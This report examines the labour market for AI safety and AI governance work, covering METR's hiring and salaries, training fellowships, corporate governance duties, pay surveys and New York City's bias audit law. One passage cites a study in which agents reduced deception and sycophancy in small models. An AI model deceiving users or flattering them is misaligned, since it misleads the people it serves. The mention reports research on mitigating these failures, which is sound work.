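Economists expect people to accept somewhat lower pay for work they find meaningful, so a developer could offer safety researchers less than equally skilled colleagues and still fill its jobs. This could explain why Anthropic and xAI advertise lower maximum salaries for safety jobs than for pretraining jobs. It could equally be that pretraining brings in more revenue, that fewer people know how to do it, or that the pretraining advertisements cover more senior ranks.

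The identical ranges at Google and OpenAI are evidence against a large discount, at least in salary. OpenAI's advertisement for agent safety researchers suggests a possible reason. Applicants "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", and OpenAI welcomes people who have only recently come to see the subject as important. Such people could just as easily take a capabilities job, so OpenAI has to offer them similar pay. Committed safety researchers then get the same pay, so some of them may be willing to accept less even though the posted ranges don't show it.

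Committed applicants might still get lower offers within an advertised salary range. If OpenAI offered one researcher $320,000 and another $430,000 for similar work, both salaries could fit the same advertisement. The difference would be visible only in individual offers, which the developers don't publish.

Anthropic offers an optional match for shares that employees donate, which suggests that it expects some of its staff to give away part of their wealth. This can be relevant to how much pay matters to them, but it's ambiguous, because a person who plans to donate shares may care less about personal income but also has a good reason to want as many shares as possible.

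Non-profits are a more direct test of whether commitment makes up for lower pay, because their staff get no shares. By Noon's multiples, a researcher who turned down a developer for a non-profit job with the same $400,000 salary would give up $200,000 to $600,000 a year. People do take non-profit jobs, but it isn't known how many of them had an offer from a developer. Commitment can make up for only so much, since METR has struggled to hire at salaries of up to $503,000.

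## METR's difficulty in hiring at salaries up to $503,000

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what the most advanced AI models can do and whether people could lose control of them. In August 2026 it had 35 staff, offered salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find as many researchers as it wanted. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that the team should ideally be many times larger. She said METR could raise the money to grow, but a shortage of people was holding it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports the interview in Chinese.

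An employer that has money but can't find people to hire is stronger evidence of unmet demand than a rise in job advertisements. But the account of METR's difficulty comes from one founder, and METR has published no figures on how long its jobs stay unfilled or how many candidates turn down its offers.

### What METR was advertising

METR had two jobs open in June (METR, 2026). One was for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience, at $285,548–$428,581. The other, for a "member of technical staff", offered $285,548–$503,116, so the $503,000 in the headlines is the top of a range. METR was also open to paying exceptional researchers "much higher" salaries. Its only other listing was a form for general expressions of interest, dated January 2023.

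METR had merged its separate researcher jobs into one notice, through which it could hire any number of people. A count of postings would therefore put METR's vacancies at two or three, although Barnes wanted to multiply its staff of 35.

METR's advertised pay has risen quickly. In March 2026, it advertised $250,000–$450,000 for both *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, apparently the same vacancy, and *Research Stream Lead*. An undated notice for research engineers gives a lower range. The lowest range is in a notice that describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as recent, which dates it to about late 2023.

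| Date of notice | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| About late 2023 | $158,000–$276,000 | $217,000 |
| Undated | $180,000–$420,000 | $300,000 |
| March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000 |
| June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | $394,332 |

The midpoint rose about 82% between the first and last rows. The two rows may cover different jobs, but the bottom and top of the range rose by almost the same proportion, which suggests a general increase in pay and not just the addition of a more senior rank.

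METR now advertises about the same salary as its richest competitors. The midpoint of its June salary range is 1% below that for OpenAI's alignment researchers and 7% below the March midpoint for Anthropic's. METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs". Unlike these companies, though, it can't offer shares. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more AI company staff might join despite the lack of shares if METR had a clear system of regulation to work within.

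### What economists mean by a shortage

A shortage in the economic sense means that employers can't fill jobs at the pay they offer, which is different from having fewer people in a job than someone thinks there should be.

The distinction mattered in the 1950s, when many Americans feared the country had too few engineers and scientists. David Blank and George Stigler, in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (1957), argued that a shortage should show up in pay. If the number of engineers employers want at recent salaries grows faster than the number available, employers bid against each other, and engineers' pay rises relative to other people's. Blank and Stigler found that engineers' relative pay had mostly fallen since 1929, so they doubted there was a general shortage.

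Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), explained how a shortage can last for years even while pay is rising. In their account, employers raise pay in response to unfilled posts, but only gradually:

pay rise per year = k × unfilled posts

Here k is the speed at which pay responds. If demand keeps growing, pay is always catching up, and the number of unfilled posts settles at:

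unfilled posts = r / (k × e)

In this simple version, r is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year, and e is the number of unfilled posts that each extra dollar of pay removes, by attracting candidates and by making some employers give up. Suppose demand adds 6 posts a year, every $10,000 of extra pay removes 3 unfilled posts, and employers raise salaries by $1,000 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage then settles at 20 posts, because salaries rise by $20,000 a year, which removes the 6 posts that demand adds. If employers raised salaries by $2,000 a year for each unfilled post instead, the shortage would settle at 10 posts.

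Employers may be slow to raise pay because they take time to realise that low pay is why a search is failing, and a non-profit may have to persuade its donors before it changes its budget. A raise for new staff also tends to spread to existing staff. If METR had to offer $50,000 more to attract one extra researcher and gave the same raise to 25 technical staff, those raises would add $1.25 million a year on top of the new researcher's salary. Supply also responds slowly, because people who enter the field for higher salaries today won't have five years' experience until about five years from now.

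An employer might also leave a post empty rather than lower its standard. A newcomer who does 30 useful hours of work a week but takes up 10 hours of a senior colleague's time adds nothing if an hour of the senior's time is worth three of the newcomer's. At METR, a careless evaluation of an unreleased model could also mislead the developer and governments that rely on the result. METR screens candidates with coding tests, take-home work, interviews and usually a trial of about two days in the office.

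### Which account fits METR

Rising pay and persistent vacancies look like the lasting shortage that Arrow and Capron described. Blank and Stigler's test is harder to apply because it depends on relative pay. METR's salaries have almost certainly risen faster than those in the wider economy, but the developers' salaries and share values have been rising too, so METR's pay may not have risen relative to its competitors'.

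By June, METR was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, and said that this work needed engineering and execution much more than research science. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* job requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and lists research judgement only as a bonus. It doesn't ask for a background in AI safety. Thousands of engineers at technology companies probably meet that description, so METR's difficulty in filling the job probably comes partly from what it offers, rather than only from a shortage of qualified people. For example, a qualified engineer might earn $800,000 in salary and shares elsewhere.

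Research team leaders are different because few people have run a programme of safety research, and most of them already have jobs they care about. Even a large raise might attract only a handful. In that case, e in the formula above is small and the shortage is large.

METR has since recruited some experienced people. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced that he would join METR because he thinks outsiders need to see what is happening inside AI companies. He doesn't mention pay in the post. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) covers his move and that of Josh Engels, who left Google for independent safety research. METR now lists Engels among its technical staff, along with Ryan Greenblatt, who was previously at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

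These moves support Painter's view that some company researchers will give up shares for independence. They reduce METR's shortage but create vacancies elsewhere. If most experienced candidates already work in AI safety, higher pay at METR mainly changes where they work.

Some of what METR's staff told Business Insider is about need, not economic demand. Barnes thought a reasonable society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, evaluation and research into risks. Her colleague Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people. They may well be right, but nobody has offered to pay the salaries of a field that size. Barnes has also called METR "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development, in remarks that the newsletter post *The situation we are in* reproduces. She said METR was struggling to keep up with work such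 as building new tests, responding to developers' safety claims and carrying out assessments that companies and governments request.

### Thousands of rejected applicants

METR is looking for staff, yet far more people apply to AI safety training programmes than the programmes can take. These programmes usually pay participants to spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor.

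| Programme | Places | Reported acceptance rate | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 in summer 2026 | 5–8% | 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 since early 2025 | About 1.6% | Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full time |

The numbers of places and the 75% figure come from MATS's *Summer 2026* page, MATS's home page and an Anthropic announcement. According to the announcement, over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme. The acceptance rates are less reliable. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) takes the 1.6% from a forum post and puts other selective full-time programmes at 3–10%. The MATS rate comes from one rejected applicant, who had heard it secondhand. The 40% comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*,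 an unofficial page.

Applying takes a lot of work. The rejected applicant who kept the diary *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spent 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions from individual mentors and three on a work test. If 2,000 people each spent that long, the total would be 44,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

Acceptance rates make the surplus of applicants look larger than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five programmes, which have 250 places between them. Each programme accepts 5% of its applications on average, but a quarter of the people get a place. Some of those rejected will be beginners who applied to the most selective programmes too early. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* addresses this with a grid that sorts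 programmes by how ready applicants should be, and puts MATS and the Anthropic Fellows in the most advanced group.

The flow of trained newcomers is already large for such a small field. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports 527 alumni and a move to three cohorts a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows and 75% stayed in the field, MATS alone would supply about 270 people a year, or 45% of the roughly 600 technical staff McAleese counted worldwide in 2025.

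It is unclear how much of this MATS causes. MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so the people it accepts had a good chance of finding safety work anyway. Its 2025 alumni survey got 123 replies, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful people.

### Why rejections and empty posts coexist

Most applicants to these programmes want a first job in AI safety, but METR's hardest posts to fill are for people who can already lead research. An organisation may be unable to hire juniors, however many good candidates there are, until it has someone to supervise them. In its early 2026 notice for researchers, METR said its work on whether models are inclined to cause harm needed a research lead first and other researchers "down the line".

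Suppose, using invented figures, that ten safety groups each have three senior researchers, and each senior researcher can supervise two juniors. The groups can then employ 60 juniors. If 1,000 apply, the groups reject 940 and may still report that a lack of talent is their main problem. However many juniors apply, the groups can employ more of them only by adding senior researchers, each of whom would create jobs for two.

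*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, 2024) draws on 31 interviews about these gaps with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorts researchers into three types. Connectors develop new lines of research by linking theory to experiment, iterators run and improve experiments, and amplifiers know enough research to be useful but are best at managing and communicating. Large developers and very small groups mostly wanted iterators. Groups with about 10 to 30 staff had the greatest need for amplifiers, because they had grown too large for a founder to supervise everybody.

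METR fits this pattern fairly well. It sought its first dedicated recruiter when it had about 20 people, according to its *Technical Recruiter* notice, and in 2026 it wanted a research lead with experience of hiring and developing researchers. However, the 31 interviews don't measure how many posts were empty, and MATS chose whom to interview. The interviews are also more than two years old, and AI agents have since become much better at running experiments.

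The MATS Residency is an intermediate step between a fellowship and a senior post. It employs up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months at $155,000–$285,000, according to cleverhack. The top of that range is almost exactly where METR's begins. If the residency works, it should turn some former fellows into candidates for jobs like METR's, but it has few places compared with the fellowships.

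### Whether mentors or money are the limit

Some people in the field think the real limit is the number of places on training programmes. On this view, many rejected applicants could do good work, but the field loses them because nobody has the time or money to train them. The high rejection rates are consistent with this, but also with most rejected applicants being unsuitable. Finding out would require comparing the careers of people who narrowly missed a place with those of people who narrowly got one.

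The MATS programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. At that ratio, 1,000 extra fellows would need about 830 extra mentors, more than all the technical staff in McAleese's count. MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing, so the same expansion would cost $43 million before housing, food and staff. A rich donor could pay that immediately, but unless each mentor took on many more fellows, the programme would need more experienced mentors than anyone could quickly find. These are also the people METR and the developers want to hire.

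A lack of money could still limit organisations with fewer supporters. METR has an unusually broad group of donors. It received its first large funding through The Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organiser TED, and its other supporters include staff of the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so it can't benefit directly from the wealth that Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 has created for its current staff.

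The rest of the non-profit field depends on fewer donors. Its largest philanthropic funder has long been Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another important source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving. A change in one donor's priorities or fortune can therefore end demand for staff abruptly, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million in its first months to causes including AI safety, and some recipients never got the money they had planned to spend on staff.

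Concentrated funding also limits how far METR's experience applies to other organizations. If METR grew fivefold and paid everyone the midpoint of its June range, it would spend about $69 million a year on salaries. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research across the whole field. Barnes may be able to raise enough to hire the people METR can find now, but if the number of available people suddenly multiplied, METR would soon run short of money, and other organizations would probably run short before it did.

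### AI agents as alignment researchers

Safety groups may need different people as AI agents take over part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. This is the work of an iterator, the kind of researcher most in demand in the 2024 MATS interviews.

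Agents are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows programme, tested whether models could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may have been hardly better than chance.

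Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly under 50% on a test of this size can be bad luck, but the newer models showed no sign of improvement.

METR found a similar weakness in work close to its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have been strict because they were judging possible substitutes for themselves, but they are also well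 qualified to judge whether an evaluation is useful.

Together these results suggest that skill at choosing problems, designing tests and recognising bad results will stay scarce for longer than the ability to run experiments. That would make METR's research leads more valuable. The effect on its engineers is less certain. Agents can write much of the code for an evaluation, so each test may need fewer people. But that could lead METR to run many more tests, and someone still has to check the results. In its job notice for evaluation staff, METR asks for people who can spot bugs in transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test.

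Junior researchers have the most to lose if employers give the experiments they now run to AI agents. They usually learn judgement by running experiments a senior colleague has chosen and seeing which were worth the effort. Employers would need fewer juniors now and might have even fewer candidates for senior posts in five years.

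## AI governance work in ordinary companies: new jobs or added duties

Banks, retailers and insurers mostly buy or adapt AI systems, so they rarely need someone to run alignment experiments. They need people to keep those systems within the law and prevent other problems. Employers are asking for this experience more often, but most of the evidence suggests that they are adding the work to compliance, privacy and legal jobs, and that the high salaries in the headlines mainly reflect how senior those jobs are.

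### The Ladders count

Ladders, a career site for jobs that pay $100,000 or more, analysed job listings for mentions of AI ethics. It found 2,529 postings at that pay level from the first eight and a half months of 2026 that required AI ethics experience, 36% more than in the same period of 2025, Royle reported in Fortune in December.

The count for 2025 must have been about 1,860, so the increase is roughly 670 postings. Allowing for random variation, the rough formula applied earlier to LinkedIn's vacancies puts the rise between 28% and 44%, so chance can't explain it. This is therefore better evidence than LinkedIn's 91%, which came without any counts. However, Ladders doesn't give its total number of listings for either year. If that total also rose by 36%, AI ethics was no more common in the listings in 2026 than in 2025.

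Finance and insurance employers more than doubled their AI ethics postings, from 104 to 238, and Moody's, Citi and Deutsche Bank posted the most. This is the fastest growth Ladders reports, but the 134 added postings are a fifth of the total increase. If the finance figures cover the same months and pay range as the total, postings in all other industries grew by about 30%. Some of the finance jobs may also be a continuation of older work, since US banks have long employed people to check their statistical models, and regulators issued detailed guidance on this in 2011.

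Ladders also says that it searched 72 million listings and that 5,613 postings asked for AI ethics, but gives no period for either number. Both probably cover January 2025 to mid-September 2026, because 72 million listings is roughly 20 months' worth, too many for the 2026 months alone. This estimate is based on PwC's count of US postings requiring AI skills, which rose by 472,000, or 66%, in 2025 to reach 2.8% of all postings. That implies about 42 million US postings that year.

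The 5,613 postings also roughly fit that period. The 2025 and 2026 counts total about 4,390, leaving about 1,220 for the last three and a half months of 2025. That is a little high compared with the months on either side, so the total may include some jobs that pay less than $100,000. If the periods match, employers asked for AI ethics in about one listing in 12,800. Dividing the 2,529 by 72 million would give one in 28,500, but this would compare less than nine months of AI ethics postings with about 20 months of listings.

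AI ethics postings may also be growing more slowly than AI postings in general, at 36% compared with PwC's 66%. The comparison is loose because PwC's figure is for 2025 and has no pay threshold. But if AI postings grew as fast in 2026, the share of them that asked for ethics experience fell by about 18% (1.36/1.66 ≈ 0.82). Large companies may be an exception, as CIO Dive reports that Fortune 500 hiring for AI governance and model risk skills rose 81% in a year. That figure, from the data firm Draup, counts skills, so a posting can add to it without being for a governance job.

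Only two of the 5,613 postings had the title "AI ethicist". Marc Cenedella, the founder of Ladders, told Fortune that companies hire compliance directors, risk managers and engineers, and then add "make sure the AI behaves" to the job description. The wording of the advertisements supports him. "Governance" appears in 36% of the text around the AI ethics requirement and "compliance" in 32%, compared with 13% for "bias" and 8% for "fairness".

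People who built careers as AI ethicists may not have gained much from this growth. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) reports that Lisa Talia Moretti, a UK academic who advised companies on adopting AI humanely and profitably, found in October 2024 that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff". One person's experience is weak evidence about a labour market, but it is compatible with the Ladders figures, because an employer that assigns ethics reviews to its compliance director has less reason to hire an ethicist.

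### How an added duty raises the count

Job postings can exaggerate the number of new AI governance jobs and still understate the number of people who do the work. Suppose a bank employs 20 compliance directors and replaces four of them each year. None of its four advertisements mentions AI in 2025, but all four ask for AI ethics experience in 2026. A job site would count a rise from zero to four, although the bank still has 20 compliance directors. If the bank also trains the 16 who stayed to review AI systems, the count won't include them.

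The growth in AI ethics postings has two parts:

1 + growth in AI ethics postings = (1 + growth in all postings) × (1 + growth in the share that ask for AI ethics)

If the number of compliance, legal and engineering vacancies stayed the same, the whole 36% would come from the second part, as employers rewrote their advertisements.

An added duty can still reflect real demand for a skill. Once the bank requires AI ethics experience, a compliance director without it can't get the job, and one who has it can ask for more money. The duty also takes time. If each of the 20 directors spends one day a week on AI governance, their combined time equals that of four full-time specialists. Whether employment rises depends on what happens to the directors' other work. The bank might hire four more people to do it, drop or automate some older tasks, or expect everyone to work longer hours.

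Privacy teams seem to have taken on more work without more people. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of the respondents expected their budget to fall in the next 12 months, and 22% expected it to rise. The drop in team size is suspiciously large for one year, and a change in who answered the survey may explain some of it. Still, the figures suggest that companies do not always expand their privacy teams when they give them AI to look after.

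### AI in advertisements for privacy jobs

The most detailed evidence on these added duties comes from privacy jobs. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected 2,254 US postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 postings whose titles contained one of their search terms, such as "privacy analyst" or "data protection", and whose descriptions referred to privacy responsibilities. They then used a program to search the descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and the titles for "AI" as a separate word.

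AI appeared in 51% of the postings but in only 68 job titles (6%). Some of these titles show employers adding AI to an established job. For example, "Global Privacy Counsel" became "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", and "VP, Product Privacy" became "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal".

Yener and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort the postings into 18 topics by their wording. Two of the topics centre on AI. Monitoring the risks of AI models accounts for 3.9% of postings, and legal oversight of AI products for 1.8%. So about 6% of the privacy postings seem to be mainly about AI, similar to the share based on job titles, while about half mention it.

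Employers also rarely asked for a qualification in AI governance. They mentioned the AIGP certificate 16 times, compared with 373 for CIPP, the best-known privacy certificate. AIGP was only about a year old at the time, so employers may not have known it well, but the difference also suggests that AI is a secondary part of most of these jobs.

A job advertisement can mention AI without making it part of the job, for example by describing the employer as an AI company or warning applicants that software will screen their applications. Yener and colleagues read 100 postings to improve their word lists, but did not check how often a match referred to the work itself. Their filter also let in some jobs that have little to do with privacy. One topic, labelled "Data Stewardship", has keywords such as "fiduciary", "insurance" and "estate", which seem to come from advertisements for bank staff who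 manage family trusts. This topic accounts for only 1% of the postings, so it has little effect on the 51% figure.

The study has no comparison group, so the 51% might only reflect how often employers mention AI in any advertisement. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* gives Indeed's figures for other fields. At the end of 2025, AI terms appeared in nearly 45% of postings in data and analytics, about 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources. Indeed's list of terms may be narrower or wider than the study's, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 51% and 15%, so privacy employers do seem to mention AI unusually often.

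The study provides much weaker evidence about dedicated AI governance jobs. Its abstract describes hybrid positions "alongside dedicated AI governance roles", but the search left out AI governance jobs that employers advertised without a privacy title. Yener and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how large this separate occupation is or whether it is growing.

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than four million postings for AI-related professions from 2018 to 2023. That sample should include an engineer who tests models for bias, but it would probably miss a privacy lawyer who reviews contracts for AI products. A full count of AI governance work would need postings from both AI-related and other professions.

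Measuring demand through job postings requires a careful choice of keywords. Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* searched 184 million US postings from 2019 to 2023 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" alongside "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". "Responsible" can produce false matches because many advertisements list what the employee will be responsible for. Lightcast still found few such postings, which suggests that employers were starting from a very low base.

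### The IAPP's surveys

In spring 2024, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The figure was close to 90% in organisations that already used AI and 30% in those that did not. These results appear in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), published with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software.

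Organisations can work on AI governance while hiring very few people for it. Only 8% of the organisations surveyed were recruiting an AI governance professional, although all but 10 of the 671 respondents expected to need more people for the work within a year. On average, they expected to need 9.8 more people.

The 8% is a snapshot, so it understates hiring over a year. If a search takes two months and each organisation looks for one person at a time, 8% at any moment means about 0.5 hires per organisation per year (0.08 × 12/2), which is still only a twentieth of 9.8. Unless the few organisations that were recruiting wanted dozens of people each, most of the 9.8 would have to be existing staff given a new task, or people the respondents wanted but never hired.

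The report's other results also suggest added duties. More than half of the respondents said that privacy, legal and compliance, security and IT staff had or would have additional responsibility for AI governance. Sentinella and colleagues report that primary responsibility most often lay with privacy (22%) or with legal and compliance (22%). Most AI governance teams were small, and the survey results showed no sign that they would grow much in 2025.

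The companies in the report's case studies divide the work in different ways. At Kroll, a financial and risk advisory firm, the core AI governance team is a working group of lawyers, data scientists, privacy staff and others from across the company. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS trains managers in each department as "data stewards", who help their colleagues with AI impact assessments. Mastercard combined its privacy and data strategy teams into a central AI governance programme in 2022, and has since hired some people with new skills and retrained others. All three companies would count towards the 77%, but only Mastercard's programme clearly led to new hires.

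IAPP survey respondents and their employers are not random samples, because companies that take AI governance seriously are more likely to employ IAPP members, and members who work on AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose only 40% of organisations work on AI governance, but each of them is five times as likely as the others to be in the survey. Then 77% of the organisations surveyed would be working on AI governance (0.4 × 5 / (0.4 × 5 + 0.6)). Large employers are also over-represented. About 45% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 5,000 staff, and only 8% for organisations with fewer than 100.

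Another problem with the staffing questions is that respondents were judging the needs of their own field. Few managers would say they have enough people, and 64% of respondents also thought their AI governance budget was too small. The IAPP also has an interest in the answers because it sells training and certificates, including AIGP. The survey is still useful, and its most informative number is probably the 8%, because it describes what employers were doing and doesn't make the profession look good.

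The survey data are more than two years old and were collected before most of the EU's AI Act took effect, but in August 2026 the IAPP's website still offered the 2025 edition. The association has since published a related survey of more than 600 professionals in 45 countries, summarised in Captain Compliance's *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*. That survey covers privacy, AI, cybersecurity and online safety together, so it doesn't directly update the 77%.

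### What AI governance staff earn

The IAPP's pay figures come from a separate questionnaire, which more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered in March and April 2025. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), by Kanthasamy and Jones, was also still current in August 2026. It has run its salary survey every two years since 2013, so the next edition is probably due in 2027.

| Respondents' work | Median pay | Compared with privacy only |
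|---|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 | |
| AI governance only | $151,800 | +23% |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 | +38% |

Legal and compliance staff who work on AI governance had a higher average base salary, $190,000. All these figures are unadjusted, and the people in the table probably differ in other ways besides their duties.

People who work on both privacy and AI governance earn more than those who work only on AI governance. Seniority explains this better than AI expertise does, because chief privacy officers, who earn $280,000 on average, are likely to be responsible for both. In an earlier IAPP survey cited by Yener and colleagues, 69% of chief privacy officers reported duties overseeing AI.

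Seniority alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose 200 of 1,000 privacy staff are chiefs who earn $280,000 and the other 800 earn $120,000. If 69% of the chiefs and 30% of the others have AI duties, the people with AI duties earn $178,000 on average and the rest earn $136,000, a gap of 31%, even though nobody in the example earns more for working on AI. The $280,000 and the 69% are real figures, and the other inputs are invented.

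Location probably matters too. The IAPP reports a typical base salary of $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. North American organisations also tend to have larger AI governance teams, so the AI groups may include more Americans.

The IAPP's respondents also seem to be better paid than their profession as a whole. The median salary in the US privacy postings that Yener and colleagues collected was $135,425, and the IAPP's North American figure is 40% higher. Some of the difference may arise because many advertisements are for junior posts, while people already in a job may have been promoted several times. The survey may also have attracted senior staff, which would produce the same difference. At least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certificate.

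IAPP's *Benchmarking salary for digital responsibility* describes a survey meant to find out whether pay had kept up with added responsibilities such as AI governance. A single survey can't show this because it doesn't record what the same people earned before they took on the work. About 80% of respondents had received a raise in the past 12 months, but that figure includes people with no AI duties.

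### Whether AI or seniority earns $200,000

About 41% of the AI governance, risk and ethics jobs in the Ladders data list a top salary of $200,000 or more. Ladders counted only postings that pay at least $100,000, so this figure leaves out lower-paid jobs. Ladders also doesn't report how many compliance and legal jobs without AI duties reach $200,000, so its data can't show whether AI duties raise pay.

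The best-paid example in the Fortune article is Walmart's *Group Director, Specialty Compliance and Ethics* for AI governance, advertised at up to $416,000 in San Bruno, California. In Bentonville, Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters, the same job pays at most $320,000. Both ends of the pay range are exactly 30% higher in California.

Walmart has also advertised group directors for consumer protection and for US ethics. Outside compliance, its *(USA) Group Director, People* works in human resources, and its *Senior Director, Software Engineering* runs a team that builds AI tools. Walmart's *Director, Specialty Compliance and Ethics* for AI governance is one grade below the group directors and has counterparts in international privacy and product safety.

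| Field | Grade | Range in Bentonville | Range in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Group director | $160,000–$320,000 | $208,000–$416,000 |
| Consumer protection | Group director | $160,000–$320,000 | Not given |
| US ethics | Group director | $160,000–$320,000 | Not given |
| Human resources | Group director | $160,000–$320,000 | Not given |
| Software engineering | Senior director | $160,000–$320,000 | $208,000–$416,000 |
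| AI governance | Director | $110,000–$220,000 | Not given |
| International privacy | Director | $110,000–$220,000 | Not given |
| Product safety | Director | $110,000–$220,000 | Not given |

At Walmart, AI governance does not raise the pay range for either directors or group directors. Promotion from director to group director raises the midpoint by 45%, from $165,000 to $240,000. The formal minimum qualifications for the AI governance group director are also the same as for consumer protection, including five years' experience with Microsoft Office. Walmart wanted at least ten years' experience in governance, risk, policy or compliance for the AI job, but only "preferably" in AI.

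Walmart could still pay more for AI expertise within each range, since the top is twice the bottom. An employer can also pay more for a scarce skill by giving the job a higher grade. But the $416,000 figure is evidence of what Walmart pays senior managers in California, not of what it pays for AI governance.

A keyword search of the directors' advertisements can also easily pick up the wrong job. Walmart's compliance director for its online marketplace, advertised at the same $110,000–$220,000, uses AI to find products that break the marketplace's rules. The words "AI", "compliance" and "policy" appear repeatedly in the advertisement, but the job is not to govern AI.

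Some companies do create jobs mainly for AI risk. Moody's *VP-Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* job offers a US base salary of $163,300–$236,800, so it would be among the 41%. But many vice-president jobs at large financial companies would pay more than $200,000 without any connection to AI.

The IAPP also found that professionals who had taken on additional digital governance responsibilities, which include AI but also areas such as cybersecurity law, earned 16% more than those who hadn't. This is the closest thing to an estimate of what an added duty is worth, though it may also partly reflect seniority. Even if the added duties explained the whole difference, 16% of the $123,000 that privacy-only staff earn is about $20,000 a year, so AI duties would account for only a small part of a $200,000 salary.

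## New York City's bias audit law and the demand it created for auditors

Companies mostly decide for themselves how much AI governance to pay for, and many give the work to existing staff. New York City, however, made one kind of AI audit compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that rely on software to screen job candidates in the city have needed an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. Researchers found only 44 published audit reports from the law's first 16 months, although the requirement should have given AI auditors a dependable source of work.

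### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a person a score, category, ranking or recommendation, which an employer uses in hiring or promotion. Spam filters, spreadsheets and software that only transcribes interviews are exempt.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion. For example, an employer that bases its decisions 40% on a résumé score, 30% on a written test and 30% on an interview needs an audit. If it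 used the same software but gave the score and the test 35% each, it wouldn't need one, provided the score never overruled the other evidence.

An employer covered by the law can't use the tool unless an auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must then publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

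The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a year of unaudited use could cost about $547,000 (500 + 364 × 1,500).

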